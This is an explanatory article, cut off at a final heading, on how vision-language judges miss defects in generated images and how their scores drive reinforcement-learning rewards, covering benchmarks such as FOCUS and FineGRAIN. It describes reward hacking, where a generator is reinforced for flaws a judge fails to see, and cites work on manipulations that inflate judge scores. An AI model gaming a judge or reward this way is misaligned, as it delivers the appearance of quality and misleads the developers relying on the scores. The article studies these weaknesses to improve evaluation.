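# What vision-language judges fail to see in generated images

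## What is a vision-language judge and how does its score become a reward?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text as output. A vision-language judge is one used to score, compare or check images that another model, the generator, has produced from a written prompt. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive. They use the scores to rank generators on benchmarks and as the reward, the number a generator is trained to increase.

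Both uses depend on the judge detecting what is wrong with a picture. A defect is a visible fault, either a mismatch with the prompt (four apples where the user asked for three) or a malformed part (a hand with six fingers, a bakery sign that reads "BAKREY"). People spot most defects at once, but judges often miss them. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, gave four leading models pairs of images, one sound and one deliberately damaged. Under a plain scoring instruction, three of the four gave more than half of the damaged images the same score as the sound versions. A blind spot is a kind of defect that a judge systematically fails to reflect in its verdict.

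### From pixels to a verdict

Qwen3-VL, an open family of vision-language models from Alibaba, processes a picture with three modules in sequence, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Given a square picture of a woman holding three red balloons, the first module, the vision encoder, cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder can combine information from all the patches, so the vector for a fingertip also carries some information about the hand around it. The second module, the merger, is a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of neighboring vectors into one visual token. If the picture is 896 pixels on a side, it becomes 784 visual tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 pools a picture of the same size into 256, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*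 (2026). Designers have to balance detail against computation when they choose these numbers, because smaller patches keep finer detail but require more computation, as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

The language model then receives a single sequence containing the visual tokens, the generator's original prompt, and an instruction to the judge. A typical instruction is to write a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 5. The model writes both as any language model would, by predicting one piece of text at a time.

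In most current models, the image comes before the question in that sequence, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens are therefore the same whatever the instruction asks. An instruction to check the fingers does not make such a model encode them more carefully; the language model has to find the evidence in tokens that already exist. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) considered this a weakness and built CLIP-FlanT5, a scorer in which the image and question influence each other. Most later judges have kept the one-way design.

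### What a judge returns

Most commonly, the judge writes a score for one image on its own (single-image scoring). Sometimes it is given a rubric that explains what a 2 or a 4 means, and sometimes it gives separate scores for prompt adherence, image quality and other criteria.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two images for the same prompt and gives one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are unacceptable. Judges can favor whichever image comes first, so Khan and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge can also score an image against a reference, which is a known good picture for the same prompt. The reference gives the judge something concrete to check against, but most prompts don't have one.

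Another family of methods breaks the prompt into a list of questions and counts the right answers. TIFA, an early example, turns "parent pointing at child" into questions such as who is pointing at the child. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attach one to five explicit test points to each prompt in their benchmark and have Gemini 2.5 Pro check them one at a time. Some generated questions are flawed. For a prompt about one person happy on the phone and another sitting angrily, a later method, Davidsonian, generated a question about whether there was another person. Questions drawn from the prompt also cover only what it mentions, so a prompt about balloons produces no questions about fingers.

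The last format skips the writing. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues introduced, reads one of those probabilities directly:

VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

The result is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83, instead of a written "yes". *VQAScore* (Lin, 2024) argues that this is more precise than asking for a score, because models asked for a number out of 100 tend to give most images something like 90, whether the images are good or bad.

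There is evidence that judges that write their scores often produce ties, but less evidence that taking finer-grained scores from token probabilities helps. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran existing scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one visibly damaged one. UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge that writes its scores, gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. DeQA, which uses token probabilities, never tied, but it preferred the damaged image in 98 pairs, which is close to chance. ORM, another probability-based scorer, tied on 149. A finer scale doesn't help if the model doesn't detect the damage or isn't asked about it. ORM checks whether the image matches the prompt, and an image with a mangled hand can still match perfectly.

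Older scorers such as CLIPScore compare the image with the prompt without generating text. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. These scorers are fast but poor at word order and relations, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" can get similar scores for the same image.

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of judges on pairs of better and worse images, found that small scorers of the older, CLIP-based kind beat the open vision-language models of the time on prompt match and image quality. The proprietary GPT-4o had the best average score. These rankings don't describe today's judges.

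### From score to reward

The simplest uses of a score leave the generator unchanged. In filtering, a developer sets a threshold and discards images that score below it. In best-of-n selection, the generator makes several images for a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lin reports improving DALL-E 3's output this way with only three candidates.

Developers can use a judge's output to train an image generator in two ways. In the first, the judge marks one image in a pair as better, and a method such as Diffusion-DPO adjusts the generator to make that image relatively more likely than the other. The second, now very popular, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first developed for language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to apply this kind of online reinforcement learning to flow-matching generators, which start from random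 noise and refine it into a picture over many steps. Those steps normally follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set. Reinforcement learning needs alternatives to choose among, so Flow-GRPO adds a little randomness at each step. By March 2026, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 papers in this line of work.

GRPO rewards an image relative to its siblings. For one prompt the generator makes a group of images, the judge scores each, and each image *i* with score *r* gets an advantage:

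advantage of *i* = (*r* of *i* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the balloon prompt yields four pictures with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3. The mean score is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

| Image | What it shows | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three balloons, bright colors, a hand with six fingers | 5 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | Three balloons, sound hands, dull light | 4 | 0 | 0 |
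| C | Three balloons, sound hands, cluttered background | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Two balloons, sound hands | 3 | −1 | −1.41 |

Training now makes the steps that led to A more likely and the steps that led to D less likely, with limits on how far any single update can move the generator. The steps that led to B and C are neither reinforced nor discouraged. The generator never receives the judge's explanation. In the standard version, it also gets no information about which part of the work earned the reward, because the judge scores only the finished image and every refinement step gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the sixth finger in A along with the bright colors and the correct count.

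Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. If the four scores were 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, the advantages would still be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the judge barely distinguished the pictures. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage. They found that scorers often give similar images nearly equal scores, so training optimizes for noise and small biases. (If all four scores are identical, every deviation is zero and the group provides no training signal.) Wang and colleagues' alternative compares every pair within the group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. With four images and consistent verdicts, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

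Comparing images in pairs helps to the extent that a judge orders two similar images more reliably than it scores them separately. But the formula rescales win rates just as it rescales scores, and a pairwise judge that misses the sixth finger may well still rank A first.

### Counting hits and misses

Measuring how well a judge catches defects requires images that people have already labeled as defective or sound. For example, a test set might have 200 images, 50 defective and 150 sound, and the judge either flags or passes each one.

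| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound images | 15 | 135 | 150 |

Recall is the share of defective images that the judge flags, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are defective, which is 20 of 35, or 57%. The other 15 flags are false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of defect-free images that the judge flags, which is 15 of 150, or 10%.

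F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.47. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall alone can produce a middling F1 but not a high one. A judge that flagged all 200 images would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and an F1 of 0.40, only slightly lower than this judge's. Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction. The judge in the table is right on 155 of 200 images, or 77.5%, while one that never flagged anything would be right on 75%. Any single figure for a judge needs to be reported with its false alarms.

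### Where a defect gets lost

A judge can miss a defect at three points, and the score alone doesn't show which. The visual tokens may contain no trace of the defect, so no later step can recover it. The tokens may contain enough for the model to report the defect, but the answer leaves it out. Or the judge may mention the defect in its explanation and still give the image full marks. The first case calls for a better encoder or a sharper view of the image, while better training or a better question might be enough to fix the second.

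Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how errors divide between the first two. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the color, material and shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, to check whether the visual tokens supported the right word (such as "red") over its rivals. They estimated that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because probes also make mistakes, they obscured the evidence with noise, measured how often the probe then found none, and derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Forcing the model to attend more to the relevant object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the rest.

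*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar result at an earlier stage, the vision encoder. On 83 samples where altering the image hardly changed a model's answer, a simple classifier reading the encoder's output could still tell altered images from clean ones. Its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.79 across six models (chance is 0.5).

Both results suggest that judges encode much of what they miss but don't use it. The exact share is unclear, because neither experiment had models judge generated images, and the color of a traffic light is a much larger detail than a fused fingertip. Judges could fail to encode a far higher share of small defects.

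Defects that a judge mentions but ignores in its score seem to be the smallest group. Khan and colleagues had a second model read the explanations of their Gemini-based judge and look for errors the judge had named. Counting those as detected improved detection only slightly, though more in single-image scoring than in pairwise comparison. A named defect is still useful to a person who reads the explanation, but it doesn't help train a generator that receives only the score.

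## How can one test whether a judge notices a defect?

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings over a large set of images. High agreement is good evidence that the judge ranks images roughly as people do, but the judge can still miss a particular kind of defect if few of the images contain it, because those images barely affect overall agreement.

To see how little, suppose human ratings reflect an image's general quality, which varies with a standard deviation of 1, and people take off 2 points when a hand is malformed. Malformed hands appear in 5% of the images, good and bad alike. A judge that measures general quality perfectly but never notices hands will have a correlation with the human ratings of

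1 / √(1 + 2² × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.92

Most developers would happily use a judge with a correlation of 0.92, but this one has a complete blind spot for hands.

A judge's mistakes can also cancel out in an average. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared two ways of getting better pictures from a generator: having a vision-language model pick the best of 16 images, and training the generator with reinforcement learning. People clearly favored the trained generator's images. Three vision-language judges all found a smaller gap, because they passed far more of the wrong images among the best-of-16 picks than among the trained generator's. In one of two checks against people, one judge in the study also passed fewer of the correct picks (86.4%) than of the trained generator's correct images (92.1%). The first error raises the picks' pass rate and the second lowers it, so the total pass rate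 makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

A judge may also agree with the reference answer for reasons unrelated to the quality a developer cares about. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took figures from computer vision papers that show the outputs of competing methods side by side, such as depth maps, meshes and edited photographs. They asked judges which output was best on a named criterion, and counted an answer as right if it matched the paper's claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 21 judges, at 68.6%, compared with 32.2% for guessing. When the researchers dropped the criterion and asked six of the judges which output was better overall, the judges kept 86 to 97% of their accuracy, so most of the agreement had little to do with the criterion in the question.

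A more direct test uses a minimal pair, two images that differ only in one localized defect, so the judge can't get the right answer from general quality.

### How FOCUS plants a single error

The main test of this kind for recent judges is FOCUS, a benchmark Khan and colleagues published in April 2026. They chose 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks, covering skills such as counting, complex composition and rendering text. Google's image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, made a good picture for each prompt, and people reviewed the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the prompt and picture to write an instruction for an edit that would introduce one error, and the image generator made the edit.

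There are 21 kinds of error in four groups:

| Group | Damaged images | What the prompt asks for | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | 510 | A ripe yellow banana on a steel countertop | Adds a second banana |
| Scene coherence | 525 | A mossy forest with a stone bridge in the background | Redraws the bridge as a flat cartoon |
| Physical plausibility | 477 | A bowling ball that makes a trampoline sag deeply | Makes the fabric flat |
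| Text rendering | 332 | "Breathe" written on a foggy window | Changes the word to "Braethe" |

Other edits move a silver knife from the right of a basket to the left, or turn a matte pink vase glossy. Under the instructions, the errors should be easy to overlook. Most of the edited pictures still contain everything the prompt mentions.

Human annotators compared each edited image with its original. They kept an edit as a valid error if it was subtle but should clearly lower the image's score, and rejected edits that had failed or were too obvious. They made a separate set of the 519 edits that changed the picture without making it any worse, and this set is as informative as the 1,844 damaged images.

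The original doesn't have to be flawless, because the test is only whether the judge treats the damaged version as worse. What counts as a miss depends on the format:

- In single-image scoring, the judge gives the original and the damaged image the same score. If it scores several aspects separately, none of the relevant scores changes.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge fails to pick the original as the only winner. Calling both images good is a miss.
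- In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees the original as a reference and still gives the damaged image full marks.

Another way to make pairs is to generate the two images separately, one from the correct prompt and one from an altered prompt. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 365 such pairs, all checked by human reviewers. *CROC* (2025) applies a similar idea on a large scale with automatic labels, and adds a smaller set that people supervised. This method avoids the traces an editing tool might leave, but the two images differ in many incidental ways, and an automatic label is wrong whenever the generator fails to render the altered part of its prompt. Hong and colleagues had people label the clean and damaged images in their pairs, which is slow and produces a small set.

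### What four leading judges missed

Khan and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, all with the same instructions and at their highest reasoning settings. The table gives the percentage of damaged images that each judge missed.

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
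| One image, plain instruction | 46.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| One image, rubric | 46.2 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 54.2 |
| One image, named axes | 33.0 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| One image, axes and rubric | 32.1 | 34.3 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Two images, plain instruction | 31.5 | 31.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Two images, named axes | 17.7 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| One image with the original as reference | 21.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

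When scoring by axes, the judge gives separate scores for aspects such as prompt adherence, image quality, accuracy and completeness. This reduced misses for every judge. A general rubric made almost no difference and slightly worsened Claude's results. The plain instruction already told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness and anatomical errors, so the axes mainly separated the scores and added little new information about what to look for.

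Seeing both images helped more. With the plain instruction, GPT-5.4 missed 53.6% of the errors in single images and 31.8% in pairs. Even with axes and the undamaged image beside the damaged one, the judges missed between a sixth and a quarter of the errors.

Giving the judge the original as a reference worked less well than the best pairwise comparisons. Khan and colleagues improved the method by replacing the original with a fresh, correct image for the same prompt, which reduced Gemini's misses from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They conclude that judges benefit from references that are correct but look different. The judges may instead take points off any image that doesn't resemble the reference, which would catch more errors but also penalize more sound images. Khan and colleagues report only the misses for this experiment, and those fit both explanations.

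Errors of physical plausibility were the hardest to catch in both single-image scoring and pairwise comparison, on average across the four judges. To catch the trampoline error, a judge has to find the ball and the fabric, then work out that a heavy ball would make the fabric sag. Errors of scene coherence, such as the cartoon bridge, were the easiest. When the judges had a reference image, text errors became unusually hard to catch, which surprised Khan and colleagues. Perhaps the judges compared the overall look of the two images, which hardly changes when two letters are swapped.

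More reasoning didn't reliably help. Khan and colleagues reran the best single-image and pairwise instructions at low, medium and high reasoning settings. In single-image scoring, medium worked best and high led to many more misses. In pairwise comparison, low or medium generally beat high. They couldn't explain this because they couldn't see the models' reasoning. The table's figures all come from the highest setting, so a developer using medium might see somewhat fewer misses.

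### Did the score change because of the defect?

These miss rates count any change in score as a detection. That assumption is risky because harmless edits often change the score too. Under the plain instruction, Gemini's score changed for 53.8% of the damaged images and 45.3% of the harmlessly edited ones.

Suppose a developer has 100 damaged images and 100 sound ones, and flags every image whose score changed. The developer would flag about 54 damaged images and 45 sound ones, so a flag would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for flagging at random.

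The other judges do little better, and naming the axes hardly helps:

| Judge | Instruction | Score changed, real errors (%) | Score changed, harmless edits (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain | 53.8 | 45.3 | 8.5 |
| | Named axes | 67.0 | 56.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 46.4 | 37.3 | 9.1 |
| | Named axes | 66.0 | 57.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 46.9 | 36.0 | 10.9 |
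| | Named axes | 57.8 | 48.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Plain | 45.2 | 31.7 | 13.5 |
| | Named axes | 53.5 | 39.8 | 13.7 |

With named axes, GPT-5.4 reacted to 19.6 points more of the real errors and 19.7 points more of the harmless edits, so it got no better at telling them apart. Khan and colleagues suggest that axes make judges too sensitive to minor differences. Part of the effect may also arise because a judge that gives several scores has more chances for one of them to change. Qwen missed the most errors under both instructions, but it has the widest gap between how often it reacted to real errors and to harmless edits.

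The reference-guided results have the same problem. The judges withheld full marks from 70 to 78% of the damaged images, but also from 64 to 70% of the harmlessly edited ones.

One reason for caution is that these figures ignore the direction of the change. If real errors nearly always lower the score and harmless edits raise it as often as they lower it, the scores contain more information than the gap suggests. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, use measures that avoid this problem. They studied judges of written answers about images, but the measures would work for generated images too. If *y* is the original score, *y′* the score after the change and *S* the top of the scale, then

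sensitivity = average of max(*y* − *y′*, 0) / (*y* − 1)

stability = average of 1 − |*y* − *y′*| / max(*y* − 1, *S* − *y*)

Sensitivity measures how far a judge's score falls after a change that should lower it, as a share of the largest possible decrease. Stability measures how little the score moves, in either direction, after a harmless change. On a scale of 1 to 10, if a real error takes an image from 9 to 5, the sensitivity is 4/8, or 0.5. If a harmless edit takes it from 9 to 8, the stability is 7/8, or 0.875. A judge with high sensitivity but low stability is volatile, so a useful judge must score high on both.

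Two judges can be about equally stable but differ widely in sensitivity, so testing only for stability can make them look equally good. Under harmless transformations of the image, Gemini 3 Pro had a stability of 0.889 and GPT-5.1 had 0.867. When Lee and colleagues replaced the image with an unrelated one, so that the written answer no longer matched it, Gemini's sensitivity was 0.955 and GPT-5.1's was 0.296.

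It is less clear why scores move so much after a harmless edit. Some of the movement may be random variation between runs, and some may come from cosmetic changes that should not affect the score. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) reports that visual manipulations of this sort inflated the scores from every judge it tested, and that combining several made the problem worse. A judge may also reasonably score one acceptable picture above another.

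Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, used a much milder control, re-encoding each image without changing its content. They compared the effect with that of an edit that reversed the correct verdict. On average, their nine judges, which assessed written reasoning about charts and other images, changed their verdicts after 3.8% of the re-encodings and 41.0% of the edits. This gap is far wider than in FOCUS, which suggests that judges are fairly steady when only the file changes, and that much of the change in FOCUS judgments comes from visible differences that don't matter. The comparison is rough because the tasks and types of verdict differ. Scoring every unedited image twice would give a cleaner baseline for random variation.

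### Pairwise judges rarely call a tie

A judge should declare a tie between two equally good images, and FOCUS allowed its judges to do so. On pairs with a harmless edit, they declared a tie in only 20 to 35% of cases under the plain instruction and 11 to 19% with named axes. Judges missed the fewest real errors in this format, but they also reported a quality difference in most pairs that had none.

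The pairwise results are still informative. A judge that picked at random would choose the sound image at most half the time, and Gemini chose it in 82.3% of the damaged pairs, so its choices must reflect real information about which image is worse. But a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either image has a defect, because the judge picks a winner from almost any pair. A developer who already knows that one image is defective can learn a lot from the verdict, but can't use it to detect defects in the first place. In training, such verdicts would reward a generator for differences between equally sound images.

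The tie rate doesn't show which image tended to win the harmless pairs. If judges usually preferred the original, some of their success on damaged pairs might come from faint traces of editing. Khanbayov and Kurban checked for this effect in their own test with a control that had matching editing artifacts. Results for eight of the judges shifted by only 0.025 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect response to the image, so traces of editing probably weren't a major factor in that test.

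The order of the images also causes false preferences. Vu and colleagues showed six judges the same options in every rotation of their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same output each time on 64.7% of questions, and the smallest judge did so on 20.4%. Random choice would give 13.8%. Anyone using a pairwise judge should run each pair in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did.

### When the faulty image looks more familiar

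The two images in a FOCUS pair show the same scene, so the correct image's only advantage is that it lacks the defect. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) deliberately gave the faulty image an advantage too. One prompt in their benchmark, PROTOBIAS, calls for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The faulty image shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The prompt doesn't specify which animal, so a judge should prefer the image with the cockroach.

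Three generators made the images. Two vision-language models then had to agree that each image matched its own description. On an automatic measure of visual quality, the correct images averaged 76.3 and the faulty ones 76.2, so the faulty images weren't more attractive.

Roy and colleagues had people judge 900 of the pairs. The majority chose the correct image in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs. GPT-5, which scored each image separately, gave the correct one the higher score in 56%, 51% and 54% of these pairs, respectively. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did so in 27%, 38% and 32%.

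A tie counts as a failure in these results, so 50% isn't the chance level, and a score well below 50% doesn't prove that a judge prefers typical images. The pairs also differ in both the animal and the branch, so GPT-5 may have counted the branches correctly and still given the cat more points. A minimal pair could distinguish this from missing the defect, but it couldn't show whether a defect is easier to overlook in a familiar-looking picture. Both kinds of test are useful because generators often produce familiar-looking pictures with a detail wrong.

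### What these tests leave open

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the judge failed to see the defect. On a five-point scale, a judge might think an image slightly worse because a vase is glossy and still round to the same score. The annotators believed each valid error deserved a lower score, but some cases are debatable. For example, many people would forgive a second banana when the prompt asked for "a ripe yellow banana."

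Judges also sometimes mentioned an error without changing the score, but these cases explain few of the misses. They are few even though Khan and colleagues counted any mistake the judge mentioned, not only the planted one.

Khanbayov and Kurban edit an image so that a false statement about it becomes true, then check whether the judge's verdict changes to match. They point out that a verdict can stay the same because the judge ignores the image, or because the edit didn't affect what the judge read from it. To tell these apart, they also test whether the judge, shown the unedited image, rates a correct explanation above one with a planted visual error. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision, which caught the planted error every time on a set of 22 science questions but never changed its verdict to match an edit. The first test alone would have suggested that the model ignored the image.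 Across the larger datasets, the typical judge changed its verdict to match about half of the edits whose subject it could otherwise read.

A similar check for generated images would be to ask the judge directly how many bananas there are, or what word is on the window. If it answers correctly, it had the information, but the scoring instruction didn't get the judge to use it. If it answers wrongly, a better instruction may not be enough to fix the scoring.

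The errors in FOCUS also come from only two Google models. One made all the original images and the edits. The other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the edit instructions and then served as one of the four judges. It had the lowest miss rate in nearly every format. It may be the best of the four judges, but the choice of errors could have favored it. Using a second editing model would help settle the question.

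The annotators left out errors they considered too obvious, so the miss rates apply to subtle, deliberate faults. A judge that misses half of these will probably catch a larger share of the defects in an ordinary batch of images, where some are glaring. Most of the planted errors are also neatly drawn. The second banana looks normal, and "Braethe" is in neat handwriting. Generators' own failures are often messier, with fused objects and half-formed letters, and a judge that does well on one kind may not do well on the other. The 21 kinds of error don't include malformed hands or extra limbs.

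## Do judges notice wrong counts, positions and attributes?

Some defects contradict the prompt. If a user asks for "two red cups to the left of three wooden bowls," anyone can check the picture by counting the cups and bowls and looking at their positions, colors and materials. Judges are worse at this than people, as FOCUS showed with planted errors. They have improved a great deal in 2026, most of all on positions, but their accuracy still depends heavily on how a developer phrases the question.

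### Why these faults are hard to catch

A picture can fail this prompt in three ways and still contain everything the prompt names.

An image may show four bowls instead of three. Each bowl spreads over many visual tokens, and a single token may cover the edges of two bowls that touch. To count the bowls, the language model has to work out which tokens belong to the same bowl and count each bowl once, which gets harder when the bowls overlap. The model may also give the usual number without counting. *CounterCount* (2026) tests for this with pairs of images that differ only in the number of some familiar part.

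The cups may be wrongly placed on the right. Every object, number and color is then correct, so a judge that checks them one at a time finds no fault. To catch the error, the judge has to locate both groups and compare their positions. Words such as "left" can also be ambiguous. If a person in the picture faces the viewer, a cup beside their left hand is on the right side of the image, so Roy and colleagues told their judges to use the viewer's perspective. "In front of" and "behind" are harder, because the judge has to infer depth from a flat picture.

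The image may attach attributes to the wrong objects, showing wooden cups and red bowls instead of red cups and wooden bowls. Researchers call the correct pairing attribute binding. A judge that only checks whether something is red and something is wooden will pass this image. The error is subtler when two bowls are wooden and one is metal, because "wooden bowls" is mostly true.

### FineGRAIN asks without giving away the answer

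In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the obvious check of showing a judge the prompt and asking whether the image matches. They studied complaints from users of image generators, sorted the failures into 27 categories, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand for each. Wrong counts, spatial relations, and the binding of color, shape and texture each have their own category. Others cover anatomy, physics, negation and lettering.

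Five open generators (Flux, Stable Diffusion XL and three versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5) made an image for every prompt, more than 3,750 in all. A person labeled each one according to whether it contained the failure that its prompt was meant to provoke. The automatic judge then worked in three steps:

1. A language model, Llama3-70B, read the prompt and filled in a question template for that kind of failure.
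2. A vision-language model, Molmo-72B, looked at the image and answered the question.
3. The language model compared the answer with the prompt and returned a verdict, a score for ranking images, and an explanation.

The vision model doesn't need to know what the user asked for. For the cups and bowls, the difference would look like this:

| Fault in the picture | Question that repeats the prompt | Neutral question |
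|---|---|---|
| Four bowls | Are there three wooden bowls? | How many bowls are there? |
| Cups on the right | Are the cups to the left of the bowls? | Where are the cups in relation to the bowls? |
| Wooden cups, red bowls | Are the cups red? | What color and material are the cups? |

A question that mentions three bowls already supplies a plausible answer, and "yes" will often win unless the visual evidence against it is strong. With four overlapping bowls, that evidence may be weak. The neutral question gives the model no number to agree with. (The first question in the table has another problem: a picture with four wooden bowls does, strictly speaking, contain three.)

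When Hayes and colleagues also showed the vision model the original prompt, the model became more likely to confirm that the image was accurate, and it did worse on some kinds of failure. VQAScore always puts the whole prompt in its question, so one wrong detail has to outweigh several correct ones.

The answer to a neutral question can leave out the detail that matters. FineGRAIN's template for spatial relations has the vision model describe how the objects relate. If the vision model answers that the cups are near the bowls, the language model can't tell whether the cups are on the left. Some of FineGRAIN's questions also aren't neutral. The sample question for an upside-down party hat is whether the hat is inverted, and the question about physics refers directly to the prompt.

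### A judge that always answers "wrong"

On average, FineGRAIN's verdicts agreed with the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. Hayes and colleagues counted an image as passing VQAScore if it scored at least 0.9. VQAScore agreed with people most often on color binding, at 84%, and less than 30% of the time on both short and long text. Hayes and colleagues describe FineGRAIN as close to human performance on counts and long text.

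The claim about counts doesn't show that judges can count, because human labelers marked all five generators as failing every prompt in the counting category. A judge that answered "wrong" without looking at the images would have agreed with them every time. Because the category has no correct images, it can show whether a judge passes bad images, but not whether it can tell a correct count from an incorrect one. The same is true of the long text category.

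On color binding, four of the generators got more than 93% of images right and the fifth got 40%, for an average of 84%. A judge that passed every image would therefore match VQAScore's best result. On short text, where the generators succeeded about 31% of the time, the same judge would agree with people on only about 31% of images. VQAScore's best and worst categories are roughly those expected of a scorer that passes nearly everything, and Hayes and colleagues note that its scores tend to be high.

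The overall average is hard to interpret for the same reason. Across all 27 categories, the generators succeeded on about a third of the images, so always answering "wrong" would produce agreement of about 67%, almost the same as FineGRAIN's. This comparison may be unfair to FineGRAIN, because Hayes and colleagues say they first limited the evaluation to prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, which should make a constant answer less successful. But that filter would remove every counting prompt, and they still report a result for counting, so it's unclear which images the averages cover.

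A separate check by Hayes and colleagues looks better for the method. They compared three vision models on 750 prompts each, using the tailored questions. The models' verdicts matched the human labels 76.5% of the time for Molmo-72B, 75.5% for InternVL3-78B and 74.2% for Pixtral-124B. Those figures are higher than a model would get by always giving the same answer on the full set of images, but they don't separate counting from everything else.

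Cohen's kappa avoids much of this trouble by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater labels images "right" and "wrong." For a judge that passes every color-binding image, observed and chance agreement are both 0.84, so kappa is 0. For a judge that rejects every counting image, both are 1, so kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. The counting images were all labeled wrong, so they can't show whether the judge would accept a correct one.

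### One question or several?

The effect of splitting up a prompt is easier to measure. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of prompts about colors, materials and spatial relations, many with a negation such as "a non-wooden bench." Three people labeled each of 600 generated images, answering one question for every object and every statement in the prompt. The researchers then questioned eight judges in three ways. The table gives kappa, multiplied by 100, for five of the judges.

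| Judge | One question for the whole prompt | One question per element | Per element, with negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 |

Splitting the prompt into separate questions helped much more than using a larger model. Qwen3-VL-8B with separate questions did far better than Qwen3-VL-32B with a single question, and when both used separate questions, the larger model scored only 4.6 points higher. Individual annotators averaged 65.6 when compared with the majority of the other two. A judge that scores higher than this doesn't necessarily surpass people, because Elfatairy and colleagues compared the judges with the majority of all three annotators, which is a less noisy standard.

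The last column shows how sensitive judges are to phrasing. "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?" test the same attribute, but InternVL3.5-8B scored 18.8 points lower with the second phrasing. A developer who copies negated phrases from prompts into questions will get worse verdicts on the same images.

These per-element questions name the material or relation to check, so they aren't neutral in FineGRAIN's sense. But they leave out the correct details that surround a wrong one, and the right answer for a good image is sometimes "no", so a judge can't do well by always agreeing. The experiment therefore supports splitting prompts into small questions, but it doesn't show how much more a developer would gain from open questions.

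Requiring evidence can help too. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), 117 of the questions used to check the automatic evaluation needed evidence from specific parts of the image. The judge matched the human majority on 80 of them when it answered directly, and on 107 when it had to ground its answers in evidence from the image.

### Mistakes that survive a checklist

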